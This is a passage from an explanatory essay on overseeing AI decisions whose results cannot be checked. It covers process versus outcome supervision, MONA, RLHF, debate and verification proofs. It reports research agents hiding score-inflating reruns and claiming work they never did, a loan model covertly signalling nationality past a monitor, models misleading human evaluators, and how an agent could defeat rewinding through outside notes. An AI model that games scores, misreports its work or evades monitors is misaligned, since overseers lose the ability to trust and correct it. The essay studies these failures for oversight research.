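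In the example, deaths among flagged patients would rise from 60% to 90%, which should alert someone that using the model had changed something. But if the developer retrained the model on the new data, it would correctly predict 90% and the warning would disappear. Comparing total deaths before and after adoption would help, provided nothing else had changed.

### Research done by AI

AI systems can now run experiments and write papers with little help. Some of this work is easy to check, but several studies from 2026 show how much of it is not.

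In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

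The agents did all the engineering. They fixed crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every number. Their judgement was much weaker. One agent had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer said it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signals exist.

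A reader of the finished paper would see only that an idea had failed. To know that the agent had given up too soon, the reader needs some sense of what a better test would have found. The original researchers had this because they had spent months on the same question. Reviewing each paper still took days, which is one reason the study covered only two. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study and knew that AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than usual.

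Ordinary peer review is a poor substitute. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. AI reviewers raised many of the experts' objections to the agents' papers, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Since both papers were bad, nobody could tell whether it had recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

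*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that did have a numerical score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a training method. The researchers compared the models' results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That figure fell to 15% after the researchers allowed for Sol's slower training and counted only legitimate improvements. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

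People still had to check everything, even with a score. Both models had rerun nearly identical training and benefited from lucky results. If chance typically shifts a score by one point (one standard deviation), the best of ten identical runs will look about 1.5 points better than the average run. Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Both also made their methods sound newer than they were. Transcripts showed that the models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, so in this case reading the transcripts revealed a problem that was not visible in the headline result.

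| Quick to check | Slow, or needs an expert |
|---|---|
| Does the code run? | Did the experiment test the right question? |
| Do the numbers match the logs? | Did the agent abandon a good idea too soon? |
| Did the score rise? | Did the new method cause the rise? |
| Is the paper within the page limit? | Is the idea new and worth pursuing? |

Experts can make some work quick to check by deciding in advance what a good result must include. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to propose follow-ups to 15 papers and list the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine AI agents then wrote 135 papers. Producing each paper took about 14 hours on average, while grading it with an automated judge took less than half an hour.

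None of the papers met every condition. In 114 of them, the judge found integrity problems, such as claims about work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its logs. The newest models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, but it was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. The conditions are necessary, so failing them is a good reason to reject a paper, but meeting them would not prove that its findings are true.

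*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors AI checkers catch in papers that evaluate public policies, and found that the best rate rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. This removes much of the work of finding mistakes, but a paper without mistakes can still depend on an assumption that nobody can test. Manski and Nagin's two accounts of Utah's judges could both pass such a check, even though they lead to opposite conclusions.

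### Where results are cheap

In a game, the rules define what counts as winning, and a computer can test a strategy against any alternative over thousands of rounds. Programmers can run two versions of a program on the same inputs and compare the answers, whereas a hospital cannot try two treatments on the same patient under identical conditions. Software tests cover only what somebody thought to specify, but a failed test takes seconds, and a programmer can usually restore the previous version.

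AI agents have done well at research tasks where they can make many attempts and each attempt is scored soon afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues list projects of this kind in which agents reportedly beat human baselines, including one on how fast a small language model can be trained. The agents failed on the same study's open-ended questions, which had no such score.

Computer networks are an intermediate case. Engineers can simulate an internet connection and test competing control systems under the same conditions, so they can compare the simulated results of every alternative. How reliable those results are depends on the simulator. In *Learning in situ*, Yan and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned video viewers to different systems for choosing picture quality. Over a year, they streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. Sophisticated and machine-learned systems that had done well in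 simulators struggled to beat a simple rule on the real internet.

The researchers then built a system that did beat the others. Its learned component was trained on real traffic and only predicted how long the next piece of video would take to arrive. They could check each prediction moments later.

### What economists and political scientists already knew

Economists call something a credence good if buyers have trouble judging its quality even after using it. Car repairs and many medical treatments are examples. A driver can see that the mechanic replaced a part and that the car now runs, but not whether the old part would have lasted another five years. The seller usually knows more than the buyer, and can profit by selling unnecessary work or charging for work not done. In a field experiment published in 2020, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and more than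 a quarter of them recommended treatment.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. In some versions, buyers could see which service they had received. In others, sellers were liable and had to provide a service that would solve the buyer's problem. Theory predicted that either one alone would make the market efficient, but liability helped a great deal, while letting buyers see the service had at best a minor effect. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient without liability. Buyers who saw the service still did not know whether they had needed it, and an overseer who can read a rule is in a similar position.

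The political scientist James Q. Wilson described a similar problem inside government. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe what that work achieves:

| | Managers can see what the work achieves | Managers cannot see what it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see the work** | Production: paying pensions | Procedural: an army in peacetime |
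| **Managers cannot see the work** | Craft: an army at war | Coping: diplomacy |

An AI decision that can be inspected but has unknown consequences belongs with the procedural agencies. A peacetime general can watch every drill but cannot find out whether the drills would win a war. Wilson found that managers in this position rely on rules and close supervision, and judge staff by how they do the job. War makes the results visible, and commanders then usually loosen the peacetime rules, according to *Competency in Administration*, a Law & Liberty essay on Wilson's book.

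Even when results are visible, staff can falsify them. The essay gives the example of the US Veterans Administration, which falsified records to hide long waits for care.

Wilson also found that people tend to focus on whatever is easiest to see. US workplace inspectors concentrated on safety more than on health, although their agency was responsible for both. An inspector can spot a missing guard rail in seconds, but a disease caused by a chemical may not appear until years after the worker has left.

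## Should overseers reward good reasoning or good results?

Wilson's peacetime general judges soldiers by how they drill because there is no war to judge them by. In a 2022 essay for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun similarly argue that people should supervise how an AI system reaches its decisions and rely on results as little as possible. One reason is that results are hard to collect for long-range work. The other is that where people can measure results, a capable system may learn to produce good measurements without good results.

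If this is right, an overseer without outcome data may not have lost much, which counts against the view that inspection leaves the most important question open.

### The case for supervising the process

Ought plans to break a long task into short steps that each make sense on their own, and then have people demonstrate or grade the steps. For example, a system might advise a company on product launches and hiring. Under outcome supervision, developers would train it on the company's later returns, so it would learn to make whatever decisions tended to precede high returns. Under process supervision, it would learn to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor who has examined them with AI tools before the results are known.

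Ought calls this "safety by construction". If people understand the job each part of a system does, and nobody has trained the parts to raise a final score, training doesn't push the system to corrupt that score.

Ought's first example of a good process is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers trusted after years of testing it in pieces. They kept the mirrors and instruments in a cold vacuum chamber for about three months and unfolded the sunshield on the ground. In 2018, fasteners came off the sunshield's cover during an acoustic test, a fault that nobody had caught by reviewing the design.

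Ought's other examples also depend on earlier tests. Archaeologists can date the first stone tools from traces of the Earth's magnetic field in the surrounding sediment, but only because geologists have dated the field's reversals by other means. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, Ought suggests searching for studies, discarding those with a high risk of bias, and checking that the rest are randomised trials or reviews of trials. This is a careful way to collect other people's outcome data. If nobody had tested the supplement, no studies would remain, and a reader following Ought's instructions would relax the question and search again.

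When a reasoning process has worked in tested cases, that record can be evidence for its use in a new case, which is valuable when the new case has no results of its own. A thirty-year policy forecast might have this kind of evidence for some steps, such as how people respond to a tax, but not for others, such as how they will use a technology that nobody has built. Both kinds of step can be equally easy to follow.

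### What is wrong with judging by results

Ought's criticism of rewarding outcomes is stronger than its account of where trust in a process comes from. One problem with rewarding outcomes is that they depend partly on luck. Suppose 8% of patients die under one treatment system and 12% under another, and each system treats 50 patients. About 20% of the time, the worse system will have fewer deaths, and an overseer who rewards outcomes will reward the wrong system.

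People also give single results too much weight. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked students to rate other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the doctor's thinking more highly if they read that the patient had survived, although they knew everything the doctor had known. When asked, students said outcomes should not affect such ratings. They also rated a choice between gambles more highly after learning that the rejected option had turned out badly.

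This bias is a reason not to judge a single decision by its result. It is a weaker objection to judging many decisions by their average result, because luck tends to even out over thousands of cases.

Gaming gets worse with more data, because a system has more chances to learn what raises its score. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes an imagined assistant trained to maximise user satisfaction. The assistant could raise its ratings by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Developers could penalise this if they noticed it, but they would have trouble measuring whether the assistant had changed what people want.

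Finally, outcome supervision requires people to experience the outcomes before overseers can judge them. In the earlier hospital example, a trial in world B would have shown that withholding the drug was harmful, but only after about 75 extra deaths. A doctor who rejected the rule on reading it would have prevented those deaths.

### Process and outcome supervision in training

Researchers have compared the two approaches mostly in mathematics. Outcome supervision gives a model's whole solution one score, based on the final answer, while process supervision scores each step. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these scores so that people do not have to grade everything.

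Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a language task, using school word problems. They rewarded one version of a model only for correct final answers and trained another to imitate worked solutions written by people. They also used a reward model to choose the best of 96 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among correct answers |
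|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, plus an outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions, plus a process-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone produced about as many wrong answers as training on worked solutions, and it needed far less human input, a few characters per problem instead of a full solution. But the model trained only on answers more often reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The size of this gap is uncertain because the graders often disagreed. The answer-only model's rate of 19.8% is an average, which would be 7.9% counting only solutions that both graders faulted and 31.7% counting those that either faulted. For the model trained on worked solutions, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

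Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and a reward model was trained to predict the labels. The model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, would score about 0.60.

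The reward model trained with process supervision chose among many attempts at each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The two models learned from different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

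These models are now far out of date, but the studies still influence how people think about supervision. The studies are a poor guide to decisions with unknown consequences, because both used problems with known answers. Uesato and colleagues gave their step graders reference solutions. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the correct final answers, and mostly had them label solutions that looked convincing but had failed an automatic answer check. So even the "process" labels were partly based on known results.

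Mathematics also ties reasoning to results unusually closely. If every step in a calculation is valid, the answer is correct. A doctor treating sepsis can follow every guideline on blood pressure, and the patient may still do worse than with some other treatment. Uesato and colleagues expect feedback on reasoning and feedback on results to agree more in mathematics than elsewhere. They note that in other fields bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction. They generally advise basing feedback on outcomes when a "reliable and complete" measure exists, and on process otherwise.

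Developers have since found ways to score reasoning steps without human graders. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, describes one called Math-Shepherd. A model finishes a partial solution several times, and the latest step's score is the share of endings that reach the correct answer. If six of eight endings are correct, the step gets 0.75. A later method, PRIME, learns step scores from final-answer labels without generating separate endings for each step. Both methods score individual steps, as process supervision does, but they derive those scores entirely from outcomes, so nobody could calculate them for a policy whose results are decades away.

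### Is it harder to learn from results alone?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the disadvantage of training a system on a single score at the end, instead of a score for every step, can be fairly small. Their method infers the missing step scores from the totals. Suppose actions A and B together score 3, A and C score 4, and B and C score 5. Then A must be worth 1, B 2 and C 3.

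Real totals come from far more actions, so the method looks for the set of step scores that fits them best. Let H be the number of decisions in each record, n the number of records, K the number of candidate scoring rules, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Up to a constant, the error in a new policy's estimated value is then at most:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

C measures how well the records cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio, across all combinations of situation and action, of how often a combination occurs under the new policy to how often it occurs in the records. Under this bound, doubling the number of decisions could require eight times as many records to keep the error the same. This growth is steep but much slower than exponential growth.

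The improvement comes from comparing single actions instead of complete histories. Suppose that at each of 13 decisions, a policy always takes an action that doctors chose half the time. The ratio for the history is 2¹³, or 8,192, while C could be as low as 2. But this requires the recorded situation to include everything that affects what happens next, which it wouldn't if an illness went unrecorded. If doctors never took one of the new policy's actions in a given situation, C is infinite and nothing is guaranteed. The learned sepsis policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients came close to this.

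The result also applies to records that already exist, but outcome supervision can be much worse when a system has to explore and gather its own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a problem with only two decisions in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a score after each decision, the number of attempts grows only with about the square of the number of features. They also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under more favourable conditions.

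Both papers are about how much people can learn from recorded results, and neither offers a way to learn about results that nobody has seen.

### Approving an action by its foreseen value

*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method from Google DeepMind, is designed to work without seeing results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed it to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because an early step can look harmless while it prepares a later one.

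In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system chooses the action a in situation s that maximises:

immediate reward(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with a person's judgement:

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Training then works as follows:

1. The system takes an action.
2. An overseer, who has not seen what the action leads to, judges how useful it will be for the rest of the task.
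3. The system receives its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.
4. No later reward counts towards that action, however well the task turns out.

The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. It gains nothing from preparing a trick that would work later unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, the system had to rewrite invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide each one from the rewritten version alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second AI model read each rewritten application and penalised any mention of nationality.

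With ordinary training, the system learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through its wording. It described a Welsh applicant as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and an English applicant with identical figures as having "very little disposable income". The monitor almost never objected. Farquhar and colleagues exposed the hints by changing only the nationality and seeing the decisions change. They could run this test because the applications were synthetic and they could submit the same one twice.

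The MONA-trained system was about as accurate as a system can be without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. In another test, a system wrote its own checks for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write checks that were too easy. MONA produced a lower training score but better programs, as measured by checks the system had not seen. These experiments were small, with two steps per task, and were designed to make reward hacking likely.

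The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues had an unchanging copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the copy's score as the approval. The system soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happened.

MONA would make it hard to teach a system any strategy whose value people cannot foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. An overseer could ask a research team or a prediction market for a better forecast, but traders might predict a high score for a loan summary without mentioning that the score depends on a hidden code.

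A more serious limit for unverifiable decisions is that the overseer may predict their consequences wrongly. In world B, an overseer who believed the hospital records would approve of withholding the drug. MONA would train the system to withhold it, and the resulting deaths would never reduce the reward for that choice. The method stops an AI from exploiting a flawed measure over several steps, but it does not correct the overseer's false beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues presented it as a possible tool for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025.

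### When approval rewards persuasion

MONA also cannot stop a system from making a single action look better than it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this risk in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

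After the models were trained, evaluators approved their work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. Some models invented evidence for their answers, and others wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

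The study became a common example of training that teaches models to mislead people, but its setup had problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the story texts had been cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not see the story. They reran one of the three experiments with full texts and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with no sign of reward hacking. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, and they still consider the general risk plausible.

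*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said many developers have to shorten texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates reviewers without time to check long sources.

The critics argue persuasively that the original results are weak evidence about well-designed training. But the flawed version resembles supervising a decision whose consequences nobody can check. The judge saw an argument without the facts needed to settle it, and training improved the argument. The comparison is imperfect because the model usually lacked those facts too. It could not have learned to give correct answers, so the experiment does not show whether a model that knew the truth would have hidden it.

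### Showing people the consequences first

Another approach is to delay the rating until the person knows what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who rates advice immediately is rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. For example, a shopping assistant can earn a good rating by falsely saying that a television has 8K resolution.

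Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a stage before the rating. A language model simulates what the customer buys and whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the judge sees this before giving feedback. During training, the judge was also a language model. Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with an assistant trained in one of the two ways:

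| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked a required feature, and buying nothing scored 0. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

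Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead. If its errors do not depend on what the assistant told the customer, the assistant cannot benefit from them by overselling. But people can learn which decisions are good only if the simulation gets the consequences right. In the shop, the important consequence was whether a product had a certain feature, and the researchers had listed the features in advance, but nobody has such a list for septic patients. In world B, a simulator could fit the hospital's records and still predict far too few deaths under the rule, and judges who saw its results would reward the harmful rule.

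The feedback in the human study was also one-sided, because only people who bought something learned whether it met their needs. If an assistant had talked someone out of buying a suitable television, the customer would not have found out, just as a bank does not find out which rejected applicants would have repaid their loans.

Farquhar and colleagues argue against feedback based on consequences for future systems that are much more capable than people, because they think it encourages hacks over several steps, as in their loan experiment. They would keep approval based on foresight and counter flattery with other methods, such as having AI systems debate each other. The two teams tested different failures, so neither set of results refutes the other. Simulated consequences helped when an assistant could oversell a product in one conversation and the simulator had the relevant facts. Approval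 based on foresight was safer when a system could arrange its own evaluation over several steps.

### What each kind of supervision can detect

| Fault | Reviewing the reasoning | Measuring results |
|---|---|---|
| A step breaks a rule or contains a calculation error | Usually detects it | Only if the error changes the result |
| The answer is right for a bad reason | Often detects it | Misses it until the reason fails in a new case |
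| A plausible step harms people | Only if someone has evidence about that step | Detects it, given a fair comparison and enough cases |
| The system exploits the measure | If the reviewer recognises the trick | Misses it, because the measure looks good |
| Harm appears after measurement ends | Only if the reviewer foresees it | Misses it |

The first column assumes the reviewer sees the reasoning the system actually used, but Uesato and colleagues warn that a model's written steps may not match its internal computation.

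The third row is the most important for sepsis, because reviewers may approve a plausible treatment target that increases deaths. The hospital could detect the harm from results only if it compared similar patients under different targets. Without such a comparison, outcome supervision based on survival would reproduce the confounding in the hospital's records.

Each method can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Ought expects most systems to use a mixture, and gives the example of a business adviser that first selects actions that look good to people, then chooses among them using a statistical forecast of long-term results. People can veto a dangerous or dishonest plan before anyone carries it out, and results can help distinguish between plans that look equally good. When no relevant results exist, the forecast has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, and the overseer needs to know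 what that evidence is.

Ought also warns that developers will face strong pressure to train whole systems on whatever overall measure they have. For decisions with distant consequences, that measure is likely to be one available early, such as a patient's blood pressure the next morning or a user's rating at the end of a conversation.

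## Can AI help an overseer foresee consequences nobody has observed?

A blood pressure reading the next morning is a poor guide to whether a patient will survive. An overseer with nothing better could judge a debate between AI systems arguing for and against a proposed decision, or ask a capable system to predict the consequences.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In Anthropic's experiments, people who answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable language model did much better than either the model alone or people without help. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could count the mistakes.

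This kind of help works best when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a large program. A person may never find a subtle bug in it, but if an AI points out the line and an input that triggers the failure, the person can confirm the bug by running the program on that input.

To measure whether the help works, Leike also suggests planting a flaw in some answers, showing each evaluator either the original or the flawed version, and comparing how many flaws people find with and without AI. He describes a study in which people found more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model.

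This test cannot cover the most important flaw in the hospital example's argument for withholding the drug. Researchers could plant an arithmetic mistake in that argument, but the argument is the same in world A, where its conclusion is right, and in world B, where clinicians gave the drug to the sickest patients and its conclusion is wrong. Leike has a similar doubt about economic policy: "do we really have a good system for figuring out what is good policy?"

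### Debate and its assumptions

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Suppose one system says a contract with 1,000 clauses is sound and the other says it contains an error. The judge doesn't have time to read the whole contract. The second system has to say which half contains the error, then which quarter, and after about ten steps they are arguing about a single clause. The judge reads that clause and decides who wins.

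Each line of argument in a debate has to end in something the judge can settle, such as a human judgement about a clause or a fact in a database. Computer scientists call the source of these answers an oracle. In theory, if the debaters are ideal, a judge with little time can correctly decide problems far too large to solve alone.

Later versions also limit how much work the debaters must do. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a version from 2024. One AI works through the problem and reports a probability for how each step will turn out. The other may challenge any step, and the judge then checks only the challenged step. If the original claim is true, and small errors in individual steps have only a limited effect on the final answer, an honest debater can win at least two-thirds of the time, whatever the opponent does.

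Debate also assumes that the two AIs have equal abilities and that one of them argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls these assumptions potentially unrealistic. Developers can count on one AI arguing for the truth only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds a flawed argument so intricate that the opponent struggles to find the flaw.

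### Proofs that need only one AI

Chen, Kalai and Xi designed proofs that let a verifier check the work of a single untrusted AI, the prover, that is much more powerful than the verifier. Such proofs cannot work for every computation that consults an oracle, such as a person who answers questions. If a result depended on each of a million human answers, the verifier would have to check them all.

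They therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers changed. To pass off a false result, the prover must then lie about more than that fraction. One version of the proof works like this:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short code that fixes the list, so it cannot change an answer later.
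3. It proves that the listed answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks about 2/ε answers at random and puts those questions to the oracle.

The chance that the random checks miss every lie is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), or about 14%, and more checks lower it. If the oracle's answers follow a simple enough algebraic formula, another version needs only one question.

The hospital's files show how much work this could save. Suppose 300 patients died without the drug and 200 died with it, but a dishonest AI claimed that fewer died without it than with it. If everyone agrees on who received the drug, the AI would have to misreport more than 100 of the 1,000 outcomes. An overseer who checked 66 files at random would miss all the false entries less than one time in a thousand. If those 66 files matched the AI's report, the overseer could be confident about which group had more deaths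 without reading the other 934. But the files would not show whether the drug caused the difference.

Chen, Kalai and Xi assume that the verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to carry it out. They leave open the case where nobody can write such a description because nobody knows how to do the task. Forecasting a policy's effects over thirty years may be such a task.

### Rewinding the AI

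Overseers who control the computer an AI runs on can save its state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. Unlike a human witness, the AI cannot adjust its second answer to fit its first, because it has no memory of the first question.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make proofs more efficient, again for robust computations. Each run accepts a false result at most a third of the time, even if the prover has unlimited computing power, and repeating the run makes an error much less likely. The method needs no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues see as an advantage because AI is making cryptographic assumptions less certain.

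The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere the overseer does not restore. An agent with access to outside storage could record each question there and read its notes before answering the next one.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on majority votes about which digit an image showed. An image classifier cast up to 67 million votes, each based on six pixels. Reversing the result would typically have required changing about 31% of the votes, so the verifier needed only about 76 checks, however many votes there were. In the largest test, checking took about an eighth as long as counting the votes directly, although the prover needed about 60 times as long. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority from a similar number of random votes, without any prover, but the method is meant for computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers.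 Nobody has yet shown how many realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for it.

### When every statement is true

A judge can reach the correct verdict and still form a biased view of the case. Holland and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to prove a bridge unsafe and does so with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. Nobody has asked what caused the damage, so the opponent has no reason to contest that suggestion. In the hospital debate, an AI trying to discredit the drug could mislead the judge with true statements by describing only treated patients who had died.

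In the mathematical model, the debater slightly alters the probabilities it reports. If the changes are small enough, they barely affect its chance of winning, but the information they convey builds up over many rounds.

A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge a steady bias across several rounds. The smallest detectable bias shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so checking 100 rounds can catch a bias a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. In the analysis, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater with a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more checking, and the remedy covers only this way of slanting a debate.

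### A debate over the hospital rule

Suppose one AI defends the rule "withhold the drug" and another attacks it. The defender points out that 60% of patients died with the drug and 40% without it. The critic replies that clinicians may have treated the sickest patients first. Their disagreement breaks down into smaller claims:

| Disputed claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| 300 of the 500 treated patients died | The patients' files |
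| The estimate of 400 deaths assumes that both groups were equally ill | The logic of the calculation |
| Without that assumption, the rule could lead to anywhere from 200 to 700 deaths | Arithmetic |
| Clinicians gave the drug to the sickest patients | Staff who remember how they chose |
| Fewer than 60% of the treated patients would have died without the drug | Nothing in the files; a trial could answer it for similar new patients |

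A good debate would help the overseer work through the first three claims quickly, and both AIs might recommend a trial. This is valuable because an overseer who read only the rule and its reasoning might have approved the rule. But the rule saves lives only if the last claim is true. The debaters could divide that claim into claims about smaller groups of patients, but each would still be about what would have happened to people without the drug they received.

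The judge could still pick a winner based on a hunch about how clinicians behave. In the theory of debate, the judge's answers to the final questions count as correct, so a wrong hunch would lead to a wrong verdict. A judge who believed that clinicians chose patients as if at random would side with the defender in both worlds.

The claim that the rule saves lives is also not robust in the sense these proofs require. The calculation can still be right with dozens of wrong entries in the files, but one wrong answer about how clinicians chose their patients can reverse the conclusion. Debates and proofs can greatly reduce the computation and attention an overseer needs, but they do not supply missing observations.

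### Could AI find evidence that people missed?

An AI that can read a hospital's every roster, email and delivery note may find evidence outside the patient files that the overseer did not know existed. Suppose it discovers that the pharmacy once ran out of the drug, so none of the next 100 similar patients received it. About 40 of them would have died in world A and about 65 in world B. Chance would typically shift either number by about five, so the actual number of deaths would distinguish the two worlds well.

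The shortage works like an unplanned trial, provided it was unrelated to how ill the patients were and nothing else changed at the time. The AI would have made an unverifiable decision verifiable before the overseer had to approve it. This is the best reason to expect AI to help with the problem, but it depends on the hospital having treated some patients differently and recorded what happened to them.

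If no such record exists, AI could help design a test. The trial described earlier would give the rule to 500 patients and cause about 75 extra deaths in world B. If worlds A and B were the only possibilities, 100 randomly chosen patients would be enough to distinguish them, with about 15 extra deaths in world B. A clever design can therefore greatly reduce the harm involved in getting evidence. But it may not provide an answer in time for a housing policy whose effects take twenty years, or for an evacuation that happens once.

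### Keeping track of what AI agents did

An overseer may also miss evidence because an AI agent produces too much of it. For example, an agent that spends days analysing hospital records might exclude every patient with a missing lactate reading and not mention this in its final report.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for bringing such choices to users' attention. The tool extracts pieces of evidence from an agent's code or activity log and links each one to its source. It groups pieces that belong to the same activity, such as a request, the action that followed and the agent's response, and connects related groups in a graph. The tool does this with fixed rules, and a language model then reads the organised evidence and lists the decisions that the user should check.

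Sun and colleagues tested the tool on software projects. In one test, they changed five documented behaviours in a program without causing any of its existing checks to fail. In another, they deleted requirements from a task description and asked eight models to identify which of the program's behaviours the description no longer covered. The tool helped all eight locate the relevant evidence. The best score was 0.60 out of 1, compared with 0.50 without the tool.

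A user who learns about the dropped patients can ask the agent to put them back and see whether the estimate changes. This could correct a serious mistake, but the new estimate would still depend on how clinicians chose whom to treat.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing whether people understand the AI research they are in charge of. An independent auditor would select a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI. They would need to understand the design thoroughly and know the findings well, but would not have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field understands. If they failed, work on that research would stop until they could show that they understood it.

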